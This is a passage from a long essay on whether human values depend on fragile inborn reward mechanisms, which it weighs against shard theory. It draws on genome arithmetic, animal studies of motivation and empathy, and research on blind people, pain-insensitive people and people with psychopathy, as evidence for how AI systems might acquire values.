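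But this depends heavily on how we describe the observation. Suppose we know only that humans form values by some odd process. On the weird quirks view, this is certain, because all 1,000 processes are odd. On Pope's view, its probability is at least 1 in 2, if the human process counts as odd when examined closely. The ratio falls from 500 to between a half and 1, so the observation either favours neither view or slightly favours the weird quirks view.

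We know more detail than this about human rewards, but if we count it, Pope's view has to predict it too. His description fits many different sets of rewards, since "somewhat complex" could cover a lot. If 500 equally likely sets fit it, the probability of our set under his view was 1/2 × 1/500, or 1 in 1,000, the same as under his opponents' view. Similarly, any particular hand of cards is very improbable, but being dealt it is no reason to suspect the dealer unless somebody named those cards beforehand.

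The argument would be much stronger if shard theory had made detailed predictions before anyone looked at the evidence. Its defenders say it explains several human biases, but most of these were already known. To show that the theory doesn't explain everything, Pope and Turner invent an example in which people become timid around sunflowers. They say the theory can't explain this because no past rewards would have produced such a tendency. A reader objected that the theory could easily explain it, since sunflowers might remind people of nature and nature might make them timid. If a defender can find a suitable reward for any behaviour, the theory did not really predict that behaviour with a probability of a half.

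One comparison is slightly stronger evidence, although it concerns the learning algorithm and not the rewards. Yudkowsky has cited people's difficulty in multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads as a sign that a brain built for hunting on the savannah is poorly suited to other work. Pope noticed that GPT-3, a 2020 language model with no such evolutionary history, was also terrible at multiplication. So at least one apparent quirk of the human mind may be a common result of learning by adjusting many connections. Later models calculate far better, which suggests that the weakness is not inevitable in such systems.

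### What fits in a genome

Perhaps the genome is too small to contain elaborate instructions for values. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *AI and Genomics Futures Literature review* puts its length at over 3 billion bases, and the usual figure is about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, or 2 bits, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. Recording which of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, for a total of nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome.

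The genome therefore can't list the connections of an adult brain, and most of what an adult brain contains must come from general rules of growth and from learning. But a short set of rules can produce something very complicated. A spider's genome is limited in size, yet the spider can spin a web without being taught. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports that several standard artificial neural networks could be compressed by several orders of magnitude and, before any further training, perform almost as well as the fully trained versions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. If so, the number of bits it contains may be a poor guide to what it can build.

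Turner's better argument is that the genome can't specify in advance where the brain will store a learned concept. Engineers who want an AI to value trees have the same problem. The AI will form its own concept of a tree during training, but nobody can know beforehand where in the network that concept will be or how the network will encode it. The engineers therefore can't write a rule in advance that rewards the AI whenever it thinks of trees. Similarly, Turner argues, the genome can't contain a circuit that detects a child's thoughts of death and causes fear, because the concept of death will form somewhere unpredictable in the cortex. For the same reason, he thinks no inborn circuit can directly detect that a person is thinking about their family, cheating on a partner or facing someone of higher status.

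The genome does specify where signals from the senses arrive, so it could wire a crude detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the retina and connect that to a reward. Imprinting seems to work this way. A young bird becomes attached to whatever has roughly the right look early on, usually a parent but sometimes a human. On Turner's account, evolution had to use such cues to steer people towards caring about one another, while the concept of another person had to be learned.

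If Turner is right, the strong version of the hypothesis is in trouble, because it needs many finely specified values and the genome has few ways to specify them. But he isn't sure. He first put the chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent. He later put the chance that it had done so for several interesting kinds of thought at 8 per cent, then at 3 per cent. He raised this to 30 per cent in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a method that can roughly control where in an artificial network particular things are learned. The genome may be able to do something similar in the cortex.

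Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has criticised shard theory because many values are heritable. Turner answered a reader's similar objection by pointing to mathematical ability, which is also heritable even though our ancestors had little need for algebra. Genes could affect this ability by changing how fast some brain region learns, without encoding any mathematics. Turner expects genes to influence biases in a similar way.

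Even if Turner is right about location, a simple reward system can still be an unusual one. Ten yes-or-no settings take up ten bits and allow 1,024 different reward systems. One of those bits might determine whether a child finds another person's distress unpleasant or enjoyable. Changing that bit would barely alter the genome but would greatly change the adult the child becomes. Human values would then be simple but fragile, like the short password in the previous section. The genome's limits are a reason to expect few quirks, but we can't infer from them how much depends on each one.

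### The only process known to have worked

Pope argues that human values came out of two rounds of inner misalignment, first between natural selection and people's inborn rewards, and then between those rewards and what people want. Because nobody knows of another process that has produced human values, he concludes that engineers should try to find out which kinds of misalignment lead to values compatible with ours, and then deliberately cause one of them, whereas people who worry about AI usually treat inner misalignment as something to prevent.

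Turner supports this with an example from dog training. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer uses the treat to shape what the dog does next, even though lifted paws aren't the goal. Rewards can work this way in people and machines too, so a reward doesn't have to express exactly what the engineer wants.

One reader replied to Pope that a gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another, but nobody should expect the second bullet to land where the first did. Evolution was not aiming at human values, and they look like a success to us because we judge the result by those same values. Another misaligned process would also produce minds with some values, and those minds would presumably approve of them, but their values needn't be anything like ours.

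Turner agreed that most reruns of evolution would not produce human values. He thinks the human reward system is more relevant, because it has operated in billions of people and usually produced somebody with recognisably human values. But those people had nearly identical reward systems and developed in similar conditions, so they tell us little about what a different reward system would produce. The same objection applies to the screening-off argument, and both arguments depend on how closely an AI's training has to resemble a human childhood. The lack of any other known process that produces human values is also weak evidence that none could. Living things were the only known source of urea until Friedrich Wöhler made it in a laboratory in 1828, and chemists who had concluded that there could be no other source were wrong.

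The reader had a further worry that seems more serious. Humans came to care mainly about other humans. If engineers repeated the process with AI systems, those systems might come to care mainly about one another, and would at best treat people the way people treat pets.

Pope replies in effect that the resemblance could go deep, because some apparently delicate human values follow from this kind of learning. One is the desire for a varied future that still contains much of the present. Most people would object if a powerful AI replaced all human minds and bodies with something more efficient, even if the replacement also had valuable thoughts. Pope argues that a brain that has learned about dogs contains circuits for dealing with dogs, and that these circuits keep influencing its decisions. They are useful only while dogs exist, so they push the person towards futures that contain dogs. The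 same is true of circuits for music or mountains. A learning system with no human ancestry might therefore also want to keep the things it had learned about.

This explanation is attractive, though nobody has shown that circuits behave this way. It would also do better at explaining why a mind values variety in general than why it values the right things. The reader who brought up the gun remarked that a world can be full of complex patterns and still contain almost nothing people care about. For example, an AI that had learned mainly about spreadsheets might value a future filled with varied spreadsheets.

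### Rabbits and spiders

In a thought experiment about how sensitive values are to rewards, Turner imagines another version of you who grew up with two inborn rewards swapped, so that scuttling spiders gave the pleasure that small fluffy animals usually give, and vice versa. Turner thinks the two of you would mostly get along. If you had a galaxy to divide, you could agree to have bunnies in one part and spiders in another, and neither of you would want to fill all of it with your favourite animal.

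He uses the example to argue against seeing human values as one very complicated formula that an engineer must copy exactly. In his view, a person's values are many fairly simple tendencies that bargain with one another. Changing the strength of one tendency slightly changes the terms of the bargain, and the result is still acceptable to most of the others.

Nobody has raised such a person, but Turner's guess about them is plausible. Some people already keep tarantulas and dislike cats, and they get along with their neighbours. The swap is a large change to two rewards. If it leaves a person decent and reasonable, human decency can't depend on every inborn reward being as it is, which counts against the strong version of the hypothesis.

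Turner's example is much less informative about other rewards, because the two he chose have little to do with how people treat each other. His imagined person still enjoys company, still dislikes seeing others in pain, and presumably learned to share and keep promises in the ordinary way. The bargain over the galaxy depends on all of these traits. Suppose instead that the rewards for seeing someone smile and seeing someone wince were swapped. A child who felt rewarded whenever somebody winced would learn very different things from the same playground, and few people would want to make that bargain with the adult the child became. Values can be insensitive to one reward and extremely sensitive to another, so a single example can't show how sensitive they are overall. The moderate version of the hypothesis predicts this pattern.

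The bargain also requires that neither side can take everything. Two people of similar strength have reason to compromise even if they don't much like each other. A person with spider rewards and unlimited power might still be generous, but that would depend on how much they cared about the other person, which the swap didn't change.

You and your counterpart could reach a friendly settlement, but the reward that Turner swapped may determine whether anyone in your counterpart's part of the galaxy looks after rabbits. A small change in someone else's rewards could therefore matter enormously to a rabbit. People who ask whether an AI would be kind to them are partly in the rabbit's position, because they need the AI to care about them in particular, not just to have values that another AI would find reasonable.

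## Animal experiments on inborn drives and on helping

Researchers may not change a child's inborn rewards to see what kind of adult results. Comparing ordinary people helps little, because their reward systems are so alike. In animals, researchers can change one part of the process and leave the rest alone. They can route input from a different sense into a piece of cortex, delete the gene for a receptor, or ensure that a rat has never been short of salt. They also control most of the animal's history, so they can rule out much of what it might otherwise have learned. But an animal can't say what it endorses, so these experiments provide evidence about only one part of a value, its lasting influence on choice.

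### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

A 2000 study by von Melchner, Pallas and Sur offers unusually direct evidence on Pope and Turner's assumption that the cortex starts out mostly unstructured. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that, in one half of the brain, fibres from the eye grew into the relay that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. The other half kept its ordinary wiring.

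Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how researchers tested whether ferrets experienced light that reached the auditory cortex as light or as sound. They trained each ferret to go left when the normal half of its brain detected a light and right when it heard a sound. Then they showed it a light that only the rewired half could detect. If the ferrets experienced this light as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

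The researchers then destroyed the ordinary visual relay on the rewired side, and a ferret could still pick out the lights. After they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferret largely failed to respond to the lights, though it still responded to sounds. The rewired cortex had also come to resemble visual cortex somewhat. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found patches of cells that each preferred lines at a particular angle, as in normal visual cortex. But Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, had found that single cells in the rewired cortex responded more weakly than cells in normal visual cortex, and to larger areas of the scene. The ferrets also saw less fine detail with rewired cortex than with normal visual cortex.

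So input strongly affects what a piece of sensory cortex becomes, but the cortex may still differ from one area to another. Auditory and visual cortex have similar circuits and may perform much the same operations on their input, and nobody knows whether a ferret could see with its frontal cortex. Noticing a light is also an easy task.

The surgery did not change what the ferrets found rewarding, which matters more for the weird quirks hypothesis. They learned which way to go because the researchers gave them something ferrets already like. If the cortex can learn almost anything, human values probably don't depend on peculiarities in how it learns, but they may depend all the more on what rewards it.

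### A lever that rats had always avoided

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied such rewards in twelve rats that had never lacked salt. During training, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

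One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the salt lever again, this time without salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, and treated the other two levers as before. Several days later, once their salt levels had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

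These rats had learned only bad things about the lever. If desires were just the sum of past rewards, the rats should have kept avoiding the lever until they had tasted salt in their new condition and liked it.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. Leaving out a term for later events, the attraction of a cue is

W = r + log κ,

where r is what the animal has learned about the cue and κ depends on the present state of its body and brain. During training κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and W equals the learned value. Suppose that value is −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 55, the natural logarithm of κ is about 4 and W becomes +2, without any new learning. But a factor that amplified everything would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. The formula describes the reversal well, but it doesn't explain how the rat's brain picked out the lever that meant salt.

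Other rats fail a test that looks similar. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned that a lever gave them sugar water and a chain gave them food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats when they were thirsty but no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

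### How an inborn circuit can use a learned prediction

The essay's author, Steven Byrnes, studies motivation in the brain to learn how people could control the motives of a future AI that worked like a brain. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, builds up the animal's knowledge of the world. The steering part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of circuits that the genome wires directly, and it has almost no access to what the cortex has learned.

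It has access only through a large set of small predictors. Each predictor receives signals from the learning part and learns to predict one kind of bodily event. On Byrnes's account, one of them learns to predict salt on the tongue. It is useless at first, but each time salt reaches the tongue, a signal along inborn nerves corrects it. After enough trials, it becomes active as soon as the lever appears.

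For this to work, the genome only has to connect the output of the salt predictor to a particular place in the steering part, without specifying anything about levers. An inborn circuit there applies a fixed rule, roughly that a strong taste of salt is good if the body lacks salt and bad if it doesn't. The predictor was as active on the day of the test as it had been during training, but the body now lacked salt, so the same rule gave the opposite result and the rat approached the lever.

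Salt water arrived as the salt lever withdrew, eight seconds after the lever had appeared, but the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap to get a drink. Byrnes suggests that the narrow predictors respond only to events that are very close, and that even a few extra seconds and steps are too many. A broader predictor of how well things are going looks much further ahead, but it can draw only on what the animal has already experienced. He has some good evidence for this, since rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but mostly didn't open the flap to collect the food.

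If Byrnes is right, Turner's argument that the genome can't locate a learned concept in the cortex matters less than it seemed, because an inborn signal can train a predictor to find the concept. But the predictor needs such a signal to learn from, and no sense organ detects a friend's disappointment the way the tongue detects salt. An inborn concern for others would have to start from cruder signals, such as touch, cries or smell, and rely on learning for the rest. Byrnes's account is also still a theory about experiments whose results he already knew, all of which concerned food and drink.

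### Company and attachment

The desire for company may work in a similar way. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported that the hypothalamus of mice contains one group of cells that is active while a mouse is alone and another that is active when it rejoins other mice. Mice that had spent days alone sought out more contact afterwards, much as an animal eats more after a fast. They required touch to satisfy this need, so touch is plausibly one of the crude signals that an inborn social drive could use. Some strains of mice reacted to isolation much more strongly than others, so genes evidently affect the strength of the drive.

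A mouse can want company without caring how its companion fares. Prairie voles come a little closer to human affection because they form lasting pairs and prefer their own mate to a stranger. For decades, researchers attributed this bonding mainly to oxytocin, a hormone also involved in birth and milk release. Drugs that blocked its receptor stopped voles from bonding.

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to produce three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Males and females of all three lines still bonded with their mates. After seven days together, they spent more time huddling with their mate than with a stranger, as ordinary voles did. They also cared for their pups. Mothers without the receptor weaned fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk, whereas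 mother mice without the receptor lose all their pups.

Berendzen and colleagues offer two main explanations for the conflict with the earlier work. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors. Or a vole that lacks the receptor from conception may develop the same behaviour in another way, perhaps through the receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone. They looked for signs of such compensation and found none, though they could have missed subtle ones.

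Later experiments found that the receptor does matter. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that voles without the receptor showed a weaker preference for their mate when the pair had spent less time together. eLife judged the evidence solid but said it would benefit from a larger sample. Lacking the receptor affected friendships more than bonds with mates. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships* reports that females without the receptor struggled to make friends with other females, showed little preference for spending time with friends over strangers, and soon lost track of their friends in a group. Annaliese Beery, the study's principal investigator, thinks voles need oxytocin more for particular relationships than for being sociable in general.

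Voles without this receptor still became attached to their mates, but more slowly. Anyone who had read the older research and thought social attachment was fragile would have expected the loss of the receptor to destroy it. The result is some evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, but not against the moderate version, because a vole without one receptor may still find company rewarding.

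### Freeing a cage-mate

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tested whether rats would help a cage-mate trapped in a narrow plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door, but nobody had taught it how. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door regularly. Only 5 of 40 did so when the tube was empty or held a toy, or when the other rat was not trapped. In another test, a second tube held five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both tubes, and the released cage-mate got one and a half chips on average.

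Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that the rats acted from empathy. They had tried to rule out the possibility that the rats wanted company by having the door release the cage-mate into a separate space. Rats that had already learned to open the door kept doing so. But in 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported that rats that started with this arrangement learned to open the door only once it gave them contact with the cage-mate. In their interpretation, the rats in the original study had first learned to open the door for company and then continued out of habit.

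A drug experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal's group suggests that distress was part of the rats' motive for helping. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly did not free a trapped rat. They could evidently still open the door, so the drug seems to have removed a reason for freeing the other rat, possibly the free rat's own discomfort. A rat that frees its cage-mate to stop an upsetting noise helps the other rat, but it might be just as content if it could no longer hear the noise. The evidence so far fits a mixture of distress and a wish for company, and nobody has shown that the rats wanted anything for the other rat's sake.

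Prairie voles console each other in a way that is harder to explain as a search for company. In a 2016 experiment, James Burkett and colleagues separated two voles and gave one of them mild electric shocks where the other couldn't see. When the two met again, the unharmed vole groomed the stressed one sooner and for longer than it groomed a partner that had only been away. It did this for mates and relatives but not for strangers. Its own stress hormones rose to match its partner's. Meadow voles, a closely related species that doesn't form pairs, did not console stressed partners. The prairie voles' extra grooming stopped when the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in one region of the cortex. This is close to what the moderate version predicts, though the work on voles without the receptor is a reason to confirm the result by a method other than a drug.

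In 2020, Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern tested parrots that had learned to trade metal rings for nuts through a hole in the cage. The researchers gave one parrot a supply of rings but closed its hole, while its neighbour had an open hole and no rings. Seven of eight African grey parrots passed rings to the neighbour, starting with the first trial, before they could know the roles would later be reversed. They passed fewer when the neighbour had no use for them. Six blue-headed macaws in the same situation passed hardly any. The greys gave up little by helping, since they couldn't trade the rings themselves, and only eight greys, all captive, were tested. But it's hard to see their help as relief from distress, because the neighbour was only missing out on a nut.

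Even fish have something that resembles the first step. When a zebrafish sees others in alarm, it becomes alarmed too and often freezes. Ibukun Akinrinade, Kyriacos Kareklas, Rui Oliveira and colleagues reported in 2023 that fish without oxytocin or its receptors did not catch this fear. Injecting oxytocin restored the response in fish that could not make the hormone. But a fish has a selfish reason to respond to another's alarm, since a predator may be nearby, and freezing does not help the fish that was alarmed first.

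### One origin or several

The last common ancestor of humans and rats lived roughly 90 million years ago, that of humans and parrots about 320 million years ago, and that of humans and zebrafish more than 400 million years ago. If oxytocin spreads fear in zebrafish and helps produce consolation in voles because both animals inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor, that mechanism is more than 400 million years old.

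We can learn little from this about how often evolution would produce such a drive again. Suppose ten species in ten separate lineages had each evolved a drive to comfort others, while ten comparable lineages had not. We could then guess that such a lineage has about an even chance of evolving it. But if all ten species had inherited the drive from one ancestor, they would count as a single success. We would also be descended from that ancestor, so we would almost certainly observe that success however unlikely it had been, and even a trait that every vertebrate shares may have been a fluke.

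Differences between close relatives are more informative. Prairie voles console and meadow voles don't, and grey parrots helped where macaws didn't, so neither behaviour can simply be an ancient trait that all voles or all parrots have kept. Pair-living has evolved dozens of times among mammals. Caring behaviour may therefore come and go fairly easily when a species' way of life changes. But these lineages all started with much of the same biology. Berendzen and colleagues note that complex social systems have repeatedly evolved to rely on oxytocin and vasopressin. Lineages that start with the same biology will often evolve similar behaviour, which doesn't tell us what would develop in an alien lineage, or still more in an AI, that started without vertebrate biology.

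Insects are a better test because their social life evolved separately from ours. Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Nestmates dug away the sand and bit at the thread, but they did not rescue ants from another colony. Rescue has therefore evolved more than once, and it can benefit a colony of close relatives even if they have no goodwill towards outsiders. Nobody knows whether an ant feels anything while it digs.

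### What remains of the primate story

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the wince at a stranger's pain to hominid politics, but voles, which have no tribal politics, also show a stress response that matches their partner's. Primates either inherited this response, in which case it is far older than the events Yudkowsky and Soares describe, or evolved it separately, in which case it has arisen at least twice and is less of a fluke than they suggest. Either way, the most basic part of empathy was probably not a recent accident of primate evolution.

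Their story could still be right about something more recent. People feel for characters in novels and for earthquake victims they have only read about, which requires imagining a situation and not just reacting to a cry. No experiment with rats or voles shows anything comparable. The experiments also don't refute Soares's wider point about minds with different architectures, since all of these animals share much of our architecture.

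The animals mostly lack concern for outsiders, which people would want a powerful AI to have. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed strangers of a strain they had lived with but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. After sharing a cage with a single rat of the unfamiliar strain for two weeks, they helped other rats of that strain. The researchers also had mothers of one strain raise newborn rats of another. As adults, these rats helped strangers of the strain that had raised them, but not strangers of their own strain. The rats apparently inherited a readiness to help familiar kinds of rat and learned during their lives which kinds those were.

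## People with unusual senses, genes, brains or upbringings

Some people have never seen a face or felt pain, and others spent their first years with hardly anyone to smile at them. Researchers would not be allowed to cause these differences, but they can study people who have them because of illness, inheritance or bad luck. Each group is a natural experiment in which one part of value formation is different and most of the rest is ordinary. Unlike rats, these people can also say what they endorse. But the comparisons are hard to interpret, because a child who is unusual in one way is usually treated unusually as well.

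### People who have never seen a smile

Pope regards people blind from birth as good evidence that the formation of human values isn't very sensitive to the exact settings of the learning process or the rewards. Some inborn rewards probably work through sight, such as the pleasure babies take in faces, and a child born blind gets none of them. The part of the cortex that would have handled vision also takes on other functions. Yet blind people still acquire human values. Natural selection couldn't have given them a separate way to do so, because blindness was such a handicap in the ancestral environment that genes useful only to blind people would hardly have spread.

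According to the review *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, when someone grows up blind, cortical circuits that normally process vision take part in language, but the person's concepts stay largely the same.

Pope assumes that blind people have ordinary values. Few people who know anyone blind will disagree, but researchers have mostly measured how blind people think about other minds, which is narrower than values. Blindness could easily have affected this kind of thinking. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, another review, points out that a blind child can't learn about people by watching their faces and movements, and that the child's own mental life is different too.

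Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, scanned the brains of blind and sighted adults as they listened to short passages about a person's beliefs, bodily sensations, or representations that aren't beliefs. The same group of brain regions responded most to the passages about beliefs in both sighted adults and adults blind from birth. The two groups also responded similarly to passages about what somebody had learned by seeing. According to MIT News, nobody knows whether genes or experience other than sight, such as language, lay out these regions.

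Blind children may take longer to learn to reason about what other people believe. In a false-belief task, a child has to work out, for example, where somebody will look for a toy that has been moved without their knowledge. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave such tasks to children aged 7 to 10. The 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the 60 with normal sight, and the size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, found a pattern of brain responses like that of sighted children, but weaker. Blindness itself may not be the whole cause of the delay. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites research in which children whose blindness had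 a neural cause were delayed, but those with a fault in the eyes alone did as well as sighted children.

So sight may help children understand other minds, but they can understand them without it. This is only part of what Pope needs to show, because a swindler also has to know what people believe.

His point about natural selection is weaker than the rest of his argument. Selection could have favoured a way of forming values that still works when part of it fails, even though it could not have favoured a special one for blind people. Children in foraging groups spent half their lives in the dark, and babies know their mothers by voice and smell as well as by sight. If selection made human value formation robust, an AI may lack that robustness.

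A blind child also keeps most of the rewards that matter on the moderate version of the hypothesis. The child presumably enjoys hearing laughter and kind words, and being picked up, as much as a sighted child does. Blindness therefore counts against the strong version, but the moderate version and Pope predict the same result.

### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain grow up without feeling cuts, burns or broken bones, so studying them can test Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that people wince at others' pain by running their own pain system. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues did this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients rated the pain about as other people did. They were also about as ready to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody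 visibly or audibly reacted, their pain ratings were lower on average and more varied than other people's, and the clips upset them less.

The patients evidently knew that such injuries hurt, but seeing one affected them less than it did other people. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, while in the comparison group empathy scores and pain ratings were unrelated. Perhaps most people react to a crushed finger so automatically that their general level of empathy hardly matters, while someone who has never felt pain has to make an effort.

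*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people. In both groups, seeing other people's pain activated the insular cortex and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers had linked to feeling pain oneself. Danziger's team suggested that these regions respond to how upsetting a sight is. The patients might have drawn on other kinds of suffering they had known, such as grief or exclusion.

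An experiment quoted in NOI Group's *hard to ignore* also supports this reading. Researchers applied pressure that would normally hurt to two people who couldn't feel pain, and the brain regions that pain usually activates responded as usual. Activity in those regions therefore doesn't show that someone is feeling or simulating pain. The regions still matter for empathy, though. Gu, Gao and colleagues tested patients with brain damage and reached the conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*.

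Dulling ordinary adults' own pain has had mixed effects on their responses to other people's pain. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, hypnosis that relieved people's own pain also weakened their brains' responses to the pain of others. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports that 45 people with a fake painkilling gel on their right hand felt no less empathy for injuries to right hands than to left hands.

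Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem to be right about part of the wince, since people who have felt pain react more strongly to the mere sight of an injury. But concern for somebody in pain doesn't require having felt pain. Most people regularly empathise with kinds of pain they have never felt. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher quoted in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, asks how people, who have no tails, can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail.

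The story could still be true in a broader form, in which people draw on any distress of their own, because the patients still knew fear and loneliness. Testing this would require somebody who had hardly known distress of any kind. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher whose case doctors published in 2019, comes closest. She has a rare genetic deletion, feels almost no pain, and scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Nothing in her history suggests that she is callous, but she is only one person.

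### People who feel pain but are little moved by other people's

People with psychopathy lack concern for others but seem to have nearly everything else. They feel their own pain, their intelligence is usually normal, and many had unremarkable childhoods. But they feel little guilt and use other people freely. Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's 20-item checklist, and perhaps 1 per cent of adults would meet its criteria. Most people care much more about others. In a laboratory experiment mentioned in the Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince*, people were willing to pay more to reduce someone else's electric shocks than their own.

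People with psychopathy don't seem to be ignorant of morality. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked offenders to pick out the acts that would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. Offenders with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as those with low scores.

Psychopathic people differ in how they respond to others' distress. In 1997 James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners while measuring how much they sweated. The two groups responded similarly to threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun, but the psychopathic prisoners responded less to pictures of people in distress. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders and other men films of one hand caressing, hurting or pushing away another. Brain regions that were active when the men were touched in these ways responded less to the films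 in the offenders than in the other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. So they may be able to empathise but seldom do it without a reason.

This fits the moderate version of the hypothesis better than anything else in this section. A person can learn normally, grow up in an ordinary family and know what other people feel, and still not care. If that is because other people's distress isn't unpleasant to them, then a single inborn response has a very large effect on values.

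But nobody has shown that this is the cause. People with psychopathy also tend to be impulsive and hard to frighten, so they may differ from other people in more than one way. For years the leading explanation was a fault in the amygdala, a small brain region involved in fear. In a 2022 review, Philip Deming and colleagues found that most brain-scan comparisons of the amygdala in psychopathy had shown no difference.

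Genes and upbringing both clearly affect how callous children are. From a large sample of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated in 2005 that genes account for about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and other children. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on a study of 561 adopted children. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. This inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child.

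Psychopathy also leaves many ordinary human wants intact. People with psychopathy want status, comfort and entertainment, and they get bored very easily. Most of this is familiar, which counts against the strong version. However, these shared wants would be little reassurance to someone living under the absolute rule of a person with psychopathy.

### How much differences in values depend on genes

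Geoffrey Miller's criticism of shard theory depends on twin studies. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up together, any extra similarity between identical twins is probably genetic. Let h² be the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, called its heritability, and let c² be the share that goes with growing up in the same family. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

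r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = h²/2 + c².

Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives

h² = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)].

Suppose that political conservatism correlates at 0.60 between identical twins and at 0.35 between fraternal twins. Then h² is 0.50 and c² is 0.10. The remaining 0.40 comes from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error. The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. It also assumes that the twins' parents don't resemble each other in the trait, which is doubtful for politics.

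In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined nearly all the twin studies of the previous fifty years. The studies covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, with many pairs counted in several studies. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in a trait and shared upbringing for 17 per cent. For 69 per cent of the traits, the results fitted a model in which shared upbringing had no effect.

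Miller argues that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and religious and moral values are heritable too. If genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, he would expect heritability to fall as people grow up, but it often rises. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Genes also affect wiring throughout the cortex, which should be mostly random under shard theory.

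Miller isn't persuaded by Turner's argument that the genome can't locate a learned concept. He thinks it doesn't have to. Genes build slightly different brains, and the individuals whose brains work best leave more descendants. Hands and immune systems evolved the same way, even though nobody can read the design of a finger off the genome.

Pope replied that he had already expected genes to explain about half of the variation. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and a simple reward can influence very complicated values. He also sees no conflict with heritability rising with age, because the reward system keeps acting throughout life. Similarly, an AI that learns by reinforcement behaves at random at first, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its rewards as training goes on.

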